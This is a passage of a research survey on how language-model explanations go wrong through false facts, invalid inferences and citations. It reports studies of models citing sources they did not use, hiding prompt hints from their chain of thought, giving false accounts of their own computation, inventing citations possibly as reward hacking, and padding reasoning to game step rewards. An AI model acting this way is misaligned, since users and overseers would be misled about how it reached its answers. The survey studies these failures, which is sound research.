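| Dataset | What gets a label | Facts | Inference | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Each step | Support from retrieved text | Yes | The models cited nothing |
| Ye and Durrett | Whole explanation | Agreement with supplied text | Yes | No |
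| Xu and colleagues | Whole answer | Agreement with supplied text | Logical fallacies | No |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whole response | Yes | No separate label | Only if the response is correct |

REVEAL comes closest because its labels for support and logic apply to individual steps. To extend it, annotators would start with answers that contain citations and also judge whether each factual claim is true and whether the source the model cited supports it. They would have to make both judgments even when the claim is false. Otherwise, an explanation that misquotes a good source would get the same labels as one that accurately repeats a bad source.

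## Can an explanation pass all three tests and still mislead?

An explanation can have true claims, a conclusion that follows from them and accurate citations, and still mislead in two ways. The reasons it gives may have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, or its wording may suggest something false that it never states.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A rationale or citation has process faithfulness if it reflects what caused the model's answer. Suppose a model generates from its training the answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and only then selects a page to cite. Attaching a reason or citation to an answer that the model produced without it is called post-rationalisation.

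Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied this in systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is one that the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

In their example, a model has two documents. One gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the second, an ordinary support check will catch the mistake. If it cites the first, the citation is correct whether the model took the answer from that document or from memory. The output is identical in both cases, so comparing the answer with the source can't show which one the model used. To find out, a tester has to change something and run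 the model again.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant additions to the documents shouldn't affect what a model cites, provided the answer stays the same. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase from the answer, usually a very short one such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a document that the model did not cite for that phrase.
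3. The model answers the question again, with the altered document among those it receives.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the phrase.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model trained to give answers with citations. When the second answer repeated the planted phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if they had chosen the document at random, 57% if it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else. They summarise the result as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, but the figure measures how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase. The share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could be quite different.

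Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted four consecutive words from each sentence, choosing the run with the most letters.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

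The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

When the words are added to a passage that the first answer did not cite, the second term is zero. Removing them restores the original prompt, and with the settings used here the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the raw rate needs no correction. The second column below gives this rate. The other three columns cover passages that the first answer had already cited for a different sentence.

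| Questions | Uncited passage, attributable rate | Already cited passage, words planted | Already cited passage, no words planted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 points |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 points |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 points |

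The rates of 79% to 90% are an artefact of selection, though without the control they would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the answer already cited, and for these rates they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, so the rate could only fall from 100%. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%.

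The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found comes from the same kind of document. They say they looked for a citation of the planted phrase itself, which should avoid the artefact, but they ran no control to confirm this.

The control doesn't explain why the figure was 57% in the first study but 15% or less in the second, because it subtracts nothing for uncited passages. A more likely reason is that Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase. It could add the altered document and keep the original citation, whereas the Qwen model had to replace one with the other. The models, planted phrases and counting rules also differed.

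### What a moved citation proves

In the Joker example, four stray words outweighed a passage that answered the question. This shows that the model's choice of citation depends partly on matching words, but not that the model ignored the article about Ledger in the first run. The model may have found the answer there both times and chosen the citation by a separate process.

Khan and Bhuyan also raise another interpretation, that a model told to answer from the passages is just following that instruction when it cites one that now contains the words. This interpretation seems weak for "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't state anything. But when the four words make a complete claim, such as "Berlin is Germany's capital", the altered passage does support the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often each interpretation applies.

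If a citation doesn't change in the planting test, that doesn't prove it is faithful either. A model could pass the test every time by answering each question from memory and then looking carefully for the passage that best supports its answer.

Changing the facts in the passages tests the causal condition more directly. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, often a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model has relied on the passages if it gives the false number, and on memory if it repeats the original.

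When researchers changed the release date of the first iPhone in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered that the phone came out in 1967. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire, the model still gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two of the altered passages for it. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation.

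These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when they moved it by two to five years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the higher rates partly measure how implausible the substitute was. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, handled the conflict well by reporting the altered value, giving the one it remembered and warning that the source seemed wrong.

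The test also shows only what a model does when its memory and its sources disagree. When they agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could have produced 220 of its claims without any passages, but when the passages were altered, it followed them for 191 of the 220. A model's ability to produce an answer without passages is therefore poor evidence that it answered from memory.

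Post-rationalisation is most obviously harmful when the model's memory conflicts with the source. In the Seljuk example, the model's memory was right and the altered passages were wrong. If the source is right and the model's memory is out of date, the same behaviour leads the model to cite a current source for an outdated claim. That is both a factual error and an attribution error, and an ordinary check could catch both.

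Checking for support can't reveal post-rationalisation when the source and the claim agree, because the citation passes however the model came to add it. Abbas and colleagues also report that four inference classifiers did about as well as guessing at identifying which claims came from memory. But the altered passages contradicted those claims, so a good classifier should have caught many of them. The result is therefore better evidence that those classifiers were weak than that checking for support is limited.

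In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that produces citations. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how the model's tendency to start a citation changed.

That tendency depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Amplifying the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. Citing therefore seems at least partly separate from answering, which fits the Joker example. However, the evidence comes from one small model and mostly simple questions.

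### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train some search agents by rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, planted words attracted the citation at rates of 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. No agent was measurably better than the original on any of the four datasets, and R-Search was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web pages. This isn't surprising, because the rewards don't depend on the citations.

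The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points. An improvement that large would halve the rate on Natural Questions and is impossible on the web pages, where the original rate was only 2.9%. The results rule out a large improvement on the Wikipedia questions but not a modest one. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches.

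### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

The reasons in a rationale raise the same problem as citations. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, even if it doesn't report every internal computation.

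Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, computed 36 + 59 found that it combined a stored pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size with a more exact calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which was a false account of its own computation. If it had written only "6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, so the sum is 95," every claim would have been true and the conclusion would have followed, but the explanation would still have left out the stored pattern.

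Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt. Models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote a justification for it, but of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. One proposed cause is that a model processes information along many routes at once, while a written chain of thought can describe only one line of reasoning.

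Some of these failures are visible in the written explanation. A model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without comment, and checking the steps would catch this. But if a model reaches its answer by a shortcut and writes a coherent chain of reasoning that omits it, the text doesn't reveal the shortcut. Barez and colleagues say that finding it requires looking inside the model.

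Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers to find out how much researchers rely on chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. This was the case for 14 of the 35 medical papers. In the original 2025 version of their paper, they had put the overall share at about 25%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, because the reasons it does give may still have shaped the answer. Across three small open models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test, but other tests often gave different results. In many settings, replacing one of these chains with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so those chains had influenced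 the answer.

They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, more samples hardly helped. Even the best of these results is only partly reassuring, because a user normally sees one chain, which may omit the hint. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they still consider any notable amount dangerous.

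Another reply is that an unfaithful rationale can still be useful, because a reader can check it as an argument. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the explanation to verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues object that the doctor may trust the model too much, and that the explanation may hide a systematic error.

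The strength of this reply depends on the argument. It works for a formal proof, since Lean can confirm each step of the Riemann proof regardless of how Claude found it. A diagnosis is different because the evidence usually makes it likely rather than certain. A model that has already settled on a diagnosis can list the symptoms that fit and omit those that don't. Every listed symptom may be real, and a careful doctor may accept the inference, but the full list of symptoms might have led to a different diagnosis.

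Checking the argument also does little to help a reader predict the model's next answer. A model that copies diagnoses will go wrong when a new patient only superficially resembles an old one, and a reader can't tell this from the textbook explanation. Nor can a reader tell whether the patient's sex affected the diagnosis. Predicting later answers and detecting the influence of sex both require process faithfulness, but someone who only wants to verify one answer may not need it.

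Some programs avoid the problem by computing the answer from the reasons they display. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes one called ProoFVer. It turns a claim into the evidence through a series of small word changes, labels the logical effect of each change, and derives its verdict from those labels alone. The displayed proof therefore always determines the verdict, although it doesn't explain why the model chose those labels. The survey also proposes a wider test of whether the evidence a system actually consulted entails the justification it publishes. It found no general method for running this test across fact-checking systems.

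### True statements that suggest something false

A program can approve a misleading statement even when its verdict follows from its displayed proof. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) makes this argument against systems that translate claims into logic and check them with a solver. Suppose the only established fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. Each statement in the first column follows from that fact in formal logic.

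| Statement | What readers are likely to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or some other European countries will rise by 10% | Tariffs for other countries may rise |
| Tariffs for France will rise by 10%, and tariffs for France will rise by 10% | There will be two rises |
| If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will rise by 10% | If interest rates fall, the tariffs will not rise |
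| It is possible that tariffs for France will rise by 10% | They may not rise |

The first statement uses the rule "A, therefore A or B". In logic, "A or B" is true whenever at least one part is true, so it follows from A whatever B is. In conversation, people who hear "A or B" usually take both to be possible. The statement therefore suggests that other countries may face higher tariffs, which no evidence supports. A solver doesn't detect this suggestion because it tests only what the statement literally asserts.

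Chan and colleagues argue their point without running an experiment, and they don't estimate how often such statements occur. They quote real news reports that use "or", including one about whether a fire caused an explosion on a plane or a collision caused the fire. But those reports express real uncertainty, so they show that "or" is common in the news, not that writers often use it to weaken a known fact. Chan and colleagues respond to a similar doubt by pointing out that a model could learn to write such statements if doing so got its output past a logic-based filter.

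They argue that showing readers the solver's derivation would not help much, because few people would study it or notice the problem. They suggest having a language model list the conclusions people are likely to draw from a statement. A solver would then check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, and the statement's score would be the share that do. The statement about France or other countries would lose points because people are likely to conclude that other tariffs may rise, which the evidence doesn't imply.

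The paper's own discussion reveals a difficulty with its proposal. If the only evidence is that a central bank may raise interest rates, people reasonably infer that it may not raise them. That inference doesn't follow in formal logic, so even a statement that repeated the evidence word for word would lose points. The method would need a way to recognise reasonable inferences that a solver can't derive.

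Kekatos and colleagues accept the main objection, that soundness concerns what a statement literally means, whereas misleadingness concerns what people take from it. They treat this as a limit on the methods they survey, but say it matters less for arithmetical claims, and they cite a system for checking financial claims as an example. *VeriFin* (2026) explains that the system takes the relevant figures, with their units and reporting periods, from companies' official filings, and a solver checks whether the claimed result agrees with the calculation.

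The system accepted none of 92 incorrect claims in one test, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. In a second test, it accepted none of 21, while the others accepted between 4 and all 21. Kekatos and colleagues give the number of incorrect claims as 600, which doesn't match either test. Even with no mistakes in 92 claims, the system's true rate of accepting incorrect claims could be about 3%.

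These results show that the system rejects false figures, but the figures it accepts could still mislead. Suppose a company's annual profit falls from $100 million to $10 million and then recovers to $15 million. The claim that profit rose by 50% in the latest year is true, and a solver would accept it, but an investor who saw only that claim would probably think the company was doing well. Kekatos and colleagues mention similar cases elsewhere in their survey, such as a genuine quotation with its qualifying sentence removed.

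## Does reducing one kind of error reduce the others?

To find out how a remedy for one kind of error affects the others, researchers would have to measure all three kinds before and after applying it. None of the studies below does this. Most score final answers and at most one kind of error.

### Supplying documents and asking for sources

Supplying documents can correct errors caused by gaps in a model's knowledge, and it gives the model real sources to cite. These benefits can differ greatly in size. In Gao and colleagues' old ChatGPT tests, answering from passages improved citation recall far more than correctness. Neither score measures whether inferences are correct, and the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues studied often misread documents even when they had the right ones. More searching can also weaken citation support, as it did for the research agents. Yu and colleagues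 add that retrieval may move the first error to a later step instead of removing it.

Asking a model for citations without supplying any sources can increase the rate of invented citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models: three base models, trained only to predict text, and nine with further training, such as in following instructions. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones in the further-trained models and lowered it in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. With three more versions included, the difference was 41.5 points. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than asking for an answer of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

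A prompt meant to prevent missing citations can lead a model to invent them. The study's rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because a third of the questions had no correct source. Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers for looking well sourced, but the study didn't vary the reward. The models may have been following the instruction to cite.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models can either answer directly or write out their thinking first. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two modes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With Qwen3-8B, thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one on 11.74% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 7.50%, a net gain of 4.24 percentage points. Thinking also produced a net gain at the four other model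 sizes tested.

In one of their examples, a model asked which country administers Christmas Island correctly answers "Australia". When it thinks first, it confuses the island with British territories and answers "the United Kingdom". Overall accuracy doesn't show when thinking turns a correct answer into a wrong one, or whether the reasoning behind the other answers was true or valid.

In an older experiment, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with rationales before the answers and once with answers alone. Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. It usually brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues didn't score the three kinds of error in the trained model's rationales. Ye and Durrett scored two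 of them and found that factuality and consistency could move in opposite directions.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards. In the version that most of these studies use, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The simplest reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, doesn't directly target any of the three errors.

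The side effects vary. Atmakuru and Goyal found that such training made models more likely to pick false facts from their own reasoning in later tests, and the answer-rewarded search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested were not measurably better at citing. But *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an answer reward raised three small models' scores on maths and on three tests of factual accuracy. The training set included factual questions as well as maths problems, which may be why both improved.

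Wang and colleagues also reward correct answers, but they change the group each attempt is compared with. Their method, MARGO, targets answers that become wrong after thinking. It compares each attempt with the average of a group containing six attempts with thinking and two without. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and that two of the six thinking attempts and both direct ones are correct. The thinking attempts alone average −1/3, so a wrong one is 2/3 below average. The mixed group averages 0, so a wrong one is 1 below average and training discourages it more strongly.

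The table gives average accuracy on six sets of factual questions. Both trained versions used the same questions, so the mix of attempts is nearly the only difference between them.

| Model | Thinking, no extra training | Trained on thinking attempts only | Trained with MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.81% | 23.31% | 25.49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.59% | 27.92% | 29.57% |

The gain depended on choosing questions where thinking and direct answering gave clearly different results. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B barely improved. Maths accuracy also rose, by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger one. However, Wang and colleagues scored only final answers, not false statements within the reasoning, invalid inferences or citations. The trained models may therefore reach more correct answers with reasoning that is no better than before.

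### Rewarding true statements

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) add a reward for each sentence of the reasoning. A checking model compares the sentence with supplied Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the answer's score plus the average sentence score. For example, an attempt with the right answer and four sentences, two supported, one neutral and one contradicted, earns 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25.

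The FSPO method also treats sentences within an attempt differently depending on whether they are supported or contradicted. When an attempt scores above its group's average, training makes its sentences more likely, except for contradicted ones, which become less likely. When an attempt scores below the average, training still makes its supported sentences more likely.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 maths problems. Its score rose from 35.7% to 75.5% on the maths test MATH-500 and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, where the model has to recognise which of two answers is correct. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include the effect of the answer reward and the extra data. FSPO also did better on both tests than training on the same data with an answer reward alone, which is a fairer comparison. But when Li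 and Ng increased the factual questions from 4,000 to 8,000, maths accuracy fell. They didn't evaluate citations or check whether the steps followed from one another.

Hu and colleagues target a narrower problem, facts that a model knows but misstates while reasoning. They had a stronger model find the first damaging error in each of a small model's wrong solutions to maths problems. If the stronger model judged the error factual, it rewrote the step as a separate question. If the small model answered that question correctly, the researchers concluded that it had known the fact and the surrounding reasoning had misled it.

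The training signal relies on a model usually stating a known fact correctly. The model makes eight attempts at a problem and compares each step of one attempt with the other seven. A step's score rises when another attempt entails it and falls when another contradicts it, and attempts with correct answers count four times as much as the rest. Training then gives higher-scoring steps more of the credit for a good attempt, or less of the blame for a bad one. The method needs no outside source, but it would treat a mistake that most attempts share as knowledge.

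After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct made the targeted error on 16.90% of the problems, down from 22.76%. Conflicts with the problem or earlier steps rose from 7.12% to 7.68%, a difference of about 14 problems in 2,500, which could easily be chance. The comparison is with the untrained model, so an ordinary answer reward may account for part of the improvement.

"Factual" is also a broad label in this study. The instructions to the stronger model include bad arithmetic and illegal steps in solving an equation under that label. In one example, a model correctly lists the numbers that divide 220 but adds them up to 304 instead of 284, which is an entailment error by this report's definitions. Some conflicts with the problem, such as a misquoted number, are factual errors by the same definitions. The results therefore can't show how much factual or entailment errors changed, and the study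 didn't measure citations.

Hu and colleagues also trained the same models with FSPO, so the rewards can be compared directly. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Reward | MATH-500 | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 54.40 | 48.00 | 18.54 | 9.06 |
| | Answer only | 73.40 | 51.08 | 19.58 | 9.72 |
| | FSPO | 72.00 | 54.32 | 18.72 | 10.94 |
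| | Consistent steps | 74.60 | 52.42 | 21.17 | 10.58 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 78.00 | 65.00 | 45.90 | 16.40 |
| | Answer only | 84.80 | 69.80 | 54.46 | 17.80 |
| | FSPO | 83.60 | 73.42 | 49.08 | 18.73 |
| | Consistent steps | 85.40 | 71.12 | 55.32 | 19.46 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 44.60 | 65.34 | 35.50 | 15.72 |
| | Answer only | 54.00 | 69.80 | 40.27 | 23.78 |
| | FSPO | 52.80 | 68.90 | 41.13 | 25.22 |
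| | Consistent steps | 55.20 | 71.36 | 42.84 | 24.34 |

FSPO's advantage over an answer reward is much less clear here than in the original study. FSPO did better on HotpotQA and worse on MATH-500 for all three models, and results on the other two tests were mixed. Rewarding consistent steps beat the answer reward in every column, usually by a small margin.

Models can also earn a reward for true sentences without reasoning any better. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence a reward of 1 if it is faithful to the supplied text and −1 if it isn't. The model began writing correct sentences that added nothing, so the researchers added a penalty for such sentences.

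### Rewarding valid steps

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, design the reward to discourage such padding. The model solves logic puzzles and writes each step both in words and as a formula for the Z3 solver. A step earns credit if it follows from the clues, doesn't already follow from earlier steps and doesn't merely repeat a clue. The model also gains reward for a correct answer and for steps that agree with its answer, and loses some for contradictions.

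After this training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 73.7% of the puzzles in the ZebraLogic test. It solved 66.1% after training that required the same format but based the reward on the answer and readable output. On problems from a law school admission test, the figures were 72.2% and 66.5%.

Even in failed attempts, 99% of the steps that the solver could read were valid. Some of those attempts may have failed because the model stopped too early, and others because it misread a clue. The solver checks each step against the model's own translation of the clues, so a model that misreads a clue can still reason validly from a false premise, as some models did in the graph-colouring puzzles. Ali and colleagues didn't count misread clues separately, and the puzzles involve no outside facts or citations.

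Penalising an error doesn't always reduce it either. With the full reward, failed attempts contained 0.46 contradictions per 100 steps. Removing the credit for new steps but keeping the penalty for contradictions raised the rate to 6.77. Removing both gave a rate of 2.52.

A step reward can improve a model's answers while its reasoning gets worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school maths problems and changed only the reward. One version was rewarded for each calculation that matched a reference solution, and the other only for its final answer. The step-rewarded version answered 63.73% of problems correctly, and the answer-rewarded version 53.75%. But when the researchers examined the reasoning on 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded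 ones.

The abstract describes the step-rewarded reasoning as more valid, which contradicts these figures. The sample is small (about 10 valid solutions against 18), but the decline is plausible because the reward checks calculations one at a time, so a solution can include correct calculations that don't fit together. The step-rewarded solutions were also often long and repetitive. A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer gave 61.10% correct answers and 60% valid solutions.

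### Rewarding supported citations

Several projects from 2026 reward citations directly, though they reward different things:

- *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a citation reward that is 60% support and 40% format. Neatly formatted citations that support nothing could therefore still earn 0.4 out of 1. Its judge may also call a claim "fully supported" when the source backs only most of it.
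- *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. An equally good source earns nothing, and the author's own choice may have been poor.
- *FineRef* (2026) rewards good answers and citations, and also rewards the model for correctly naming the type of error in a citation before fixing it.
- *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) trains models on human judgements of which sentences need a citation. Agreement with people rose by 5.76% on average, but this addresses only missing citations, not whether a source supports the claim.

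None of these citation rewards measures whether the inferences are valid or the sources are correct. *FaithMed* (2026) covers more of the reasoning by scoring each step of a medical answer on how the model seeks, appraises and applies evidence. That could discourage misuse of a good source, but because the scores are combined into one reward, a change in the reward doesn't show which kind of error has changed.

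### Does better reasoning make models less factual?

In the table above, answer rewards raised both maths and factual scores. Comparisons between whole models often suggest that higher maths scores come with lower factual scores. In Li and Ng's tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a maths competition and 51.8% on HaluEval, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% and 70.6%. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on both, with 79.2% against 9.3% in maths and 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval. All four models are now old. The models in each pair also differ in far more than how much they reason, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

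Some of the low scores may not measure factual knowledge. Guessing on HaluEval should give about 50%, but a small model trained to imitate R1 scored 11.6%. A score that far below chance suggests many of its answers were unusable rather than mistaken.

For their October 2026 survey, Yu and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of a trade-off. They reviewed 58 sources, 34 from their main collection and 24 from a further search, and asked whether any of them showed that one specified change improves reasoning while lowering factual reliability. If ΔR is the change in reasoning and ΔF the change in factual reliability, the test requires

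ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F,

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, chosen in advance. Everything else has to match. An experiment on prompts or thinking time must use the same trained model, and an experiment on training must start from the same model and hold the other training choices fixed. Both outcomes need the same questions and evaluators before and after the change.

The evidence must also rule out effects smaller than the margins. Suppose both margins are 2 points, and a change is estimated to raise reasoning by 5 points and lower factual reliability by 3. If the plausible range for the factual change runs from −5 to −1, the result doesn't pass, because the true loss could be only 1 point.

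No source passed. The candidates failed for different reasons:

- A comparison of 12 trained systems found that factual accuracy rose under some training recipes and fell under others. All four systems that learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions, while the three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA. But data, reward and optimiser (the procedure that updates the model) varied together.
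- Gekhman and colleagues observed false facts in chains of thought but didn't insert them.
- Tests of Qwen3 with thinking on and off had no separate measure of reasoning ability, and the prompts and sampling settings differed.
- In the study by Li and Ng, training for reasoning and training for factuality changed together.

Relaxing the requirements for margins and statistical certainty didn't produce a positive result either, so the question remains open. Showing that there is no trade-off would require matched experiments precise enough to rule out a meaningful loss, and the survey found no such experiments. Interventions may also differ in their effects, so a loss from one wouldn't show that better reasoning always reduces factual reliability.

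Hu and colleagues' comparison of rewards is close to the design needed to answer this question. Switching from FSPO to an answer reward raised MATH-500 scores by 1.2 to 1.4 points and lowered HotpotQA scores by 0.9 to 1.4 points in all three models, as a trade-off would. But the maths gain is only six or seven problems out of 500, the other factual tests gave conflicting results, and the researchers repeated the evaluations but reported no repeated training runs. Yu and colleagues propose assigning rewards at random to copies of one model, with fixed data, computing budget and optimiser, and repeating the training several times. Such an experiment would also need to measure citation support to cover all three kinds of error.

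### Matching the repair to the error

For someone correcting a particular explanation, diagnosing the error correctly matters more than the uncertainty about training. Suppose a model says that a lorry can cross a bridge and will therefore arrive by noon, and cites a page for the bridge's weight limit.

If the stated limit is 40 tonnes but the real one is 30, the premise is false and needs a better source. The reasoning that follows may be sound, but whoever corrects the limit has to redo that reasoning with the new figure. They probably also have to remove the old citation, since it may not support the corrected limit.

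If the limit is right but the model compares it with the lorry's empty weight, the inference is wrong, and finding another source for the limit won't fix it. The model has to use the loaded weight instead. If the lorry turns out to be too heavy, the arrival time has to change too, because it depends on the crossing. Yu and colleagues warn that a model may accept a correction to one step and still give the same final answer, so that answer should be checked separately. A mistake that the model has already discarded doesn't need this follow-up.

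If the limit is right but the cited page describes another bridge, the claim needs a new source, and the writer should withdraw the claim if nobody can find one. The advice to cross then has no stated basis, even though every remaining sentence may be true.

Asking the model to reconsider is a weaker check than consulting a source or redoing the comparison, because the model may repeat a false premise.
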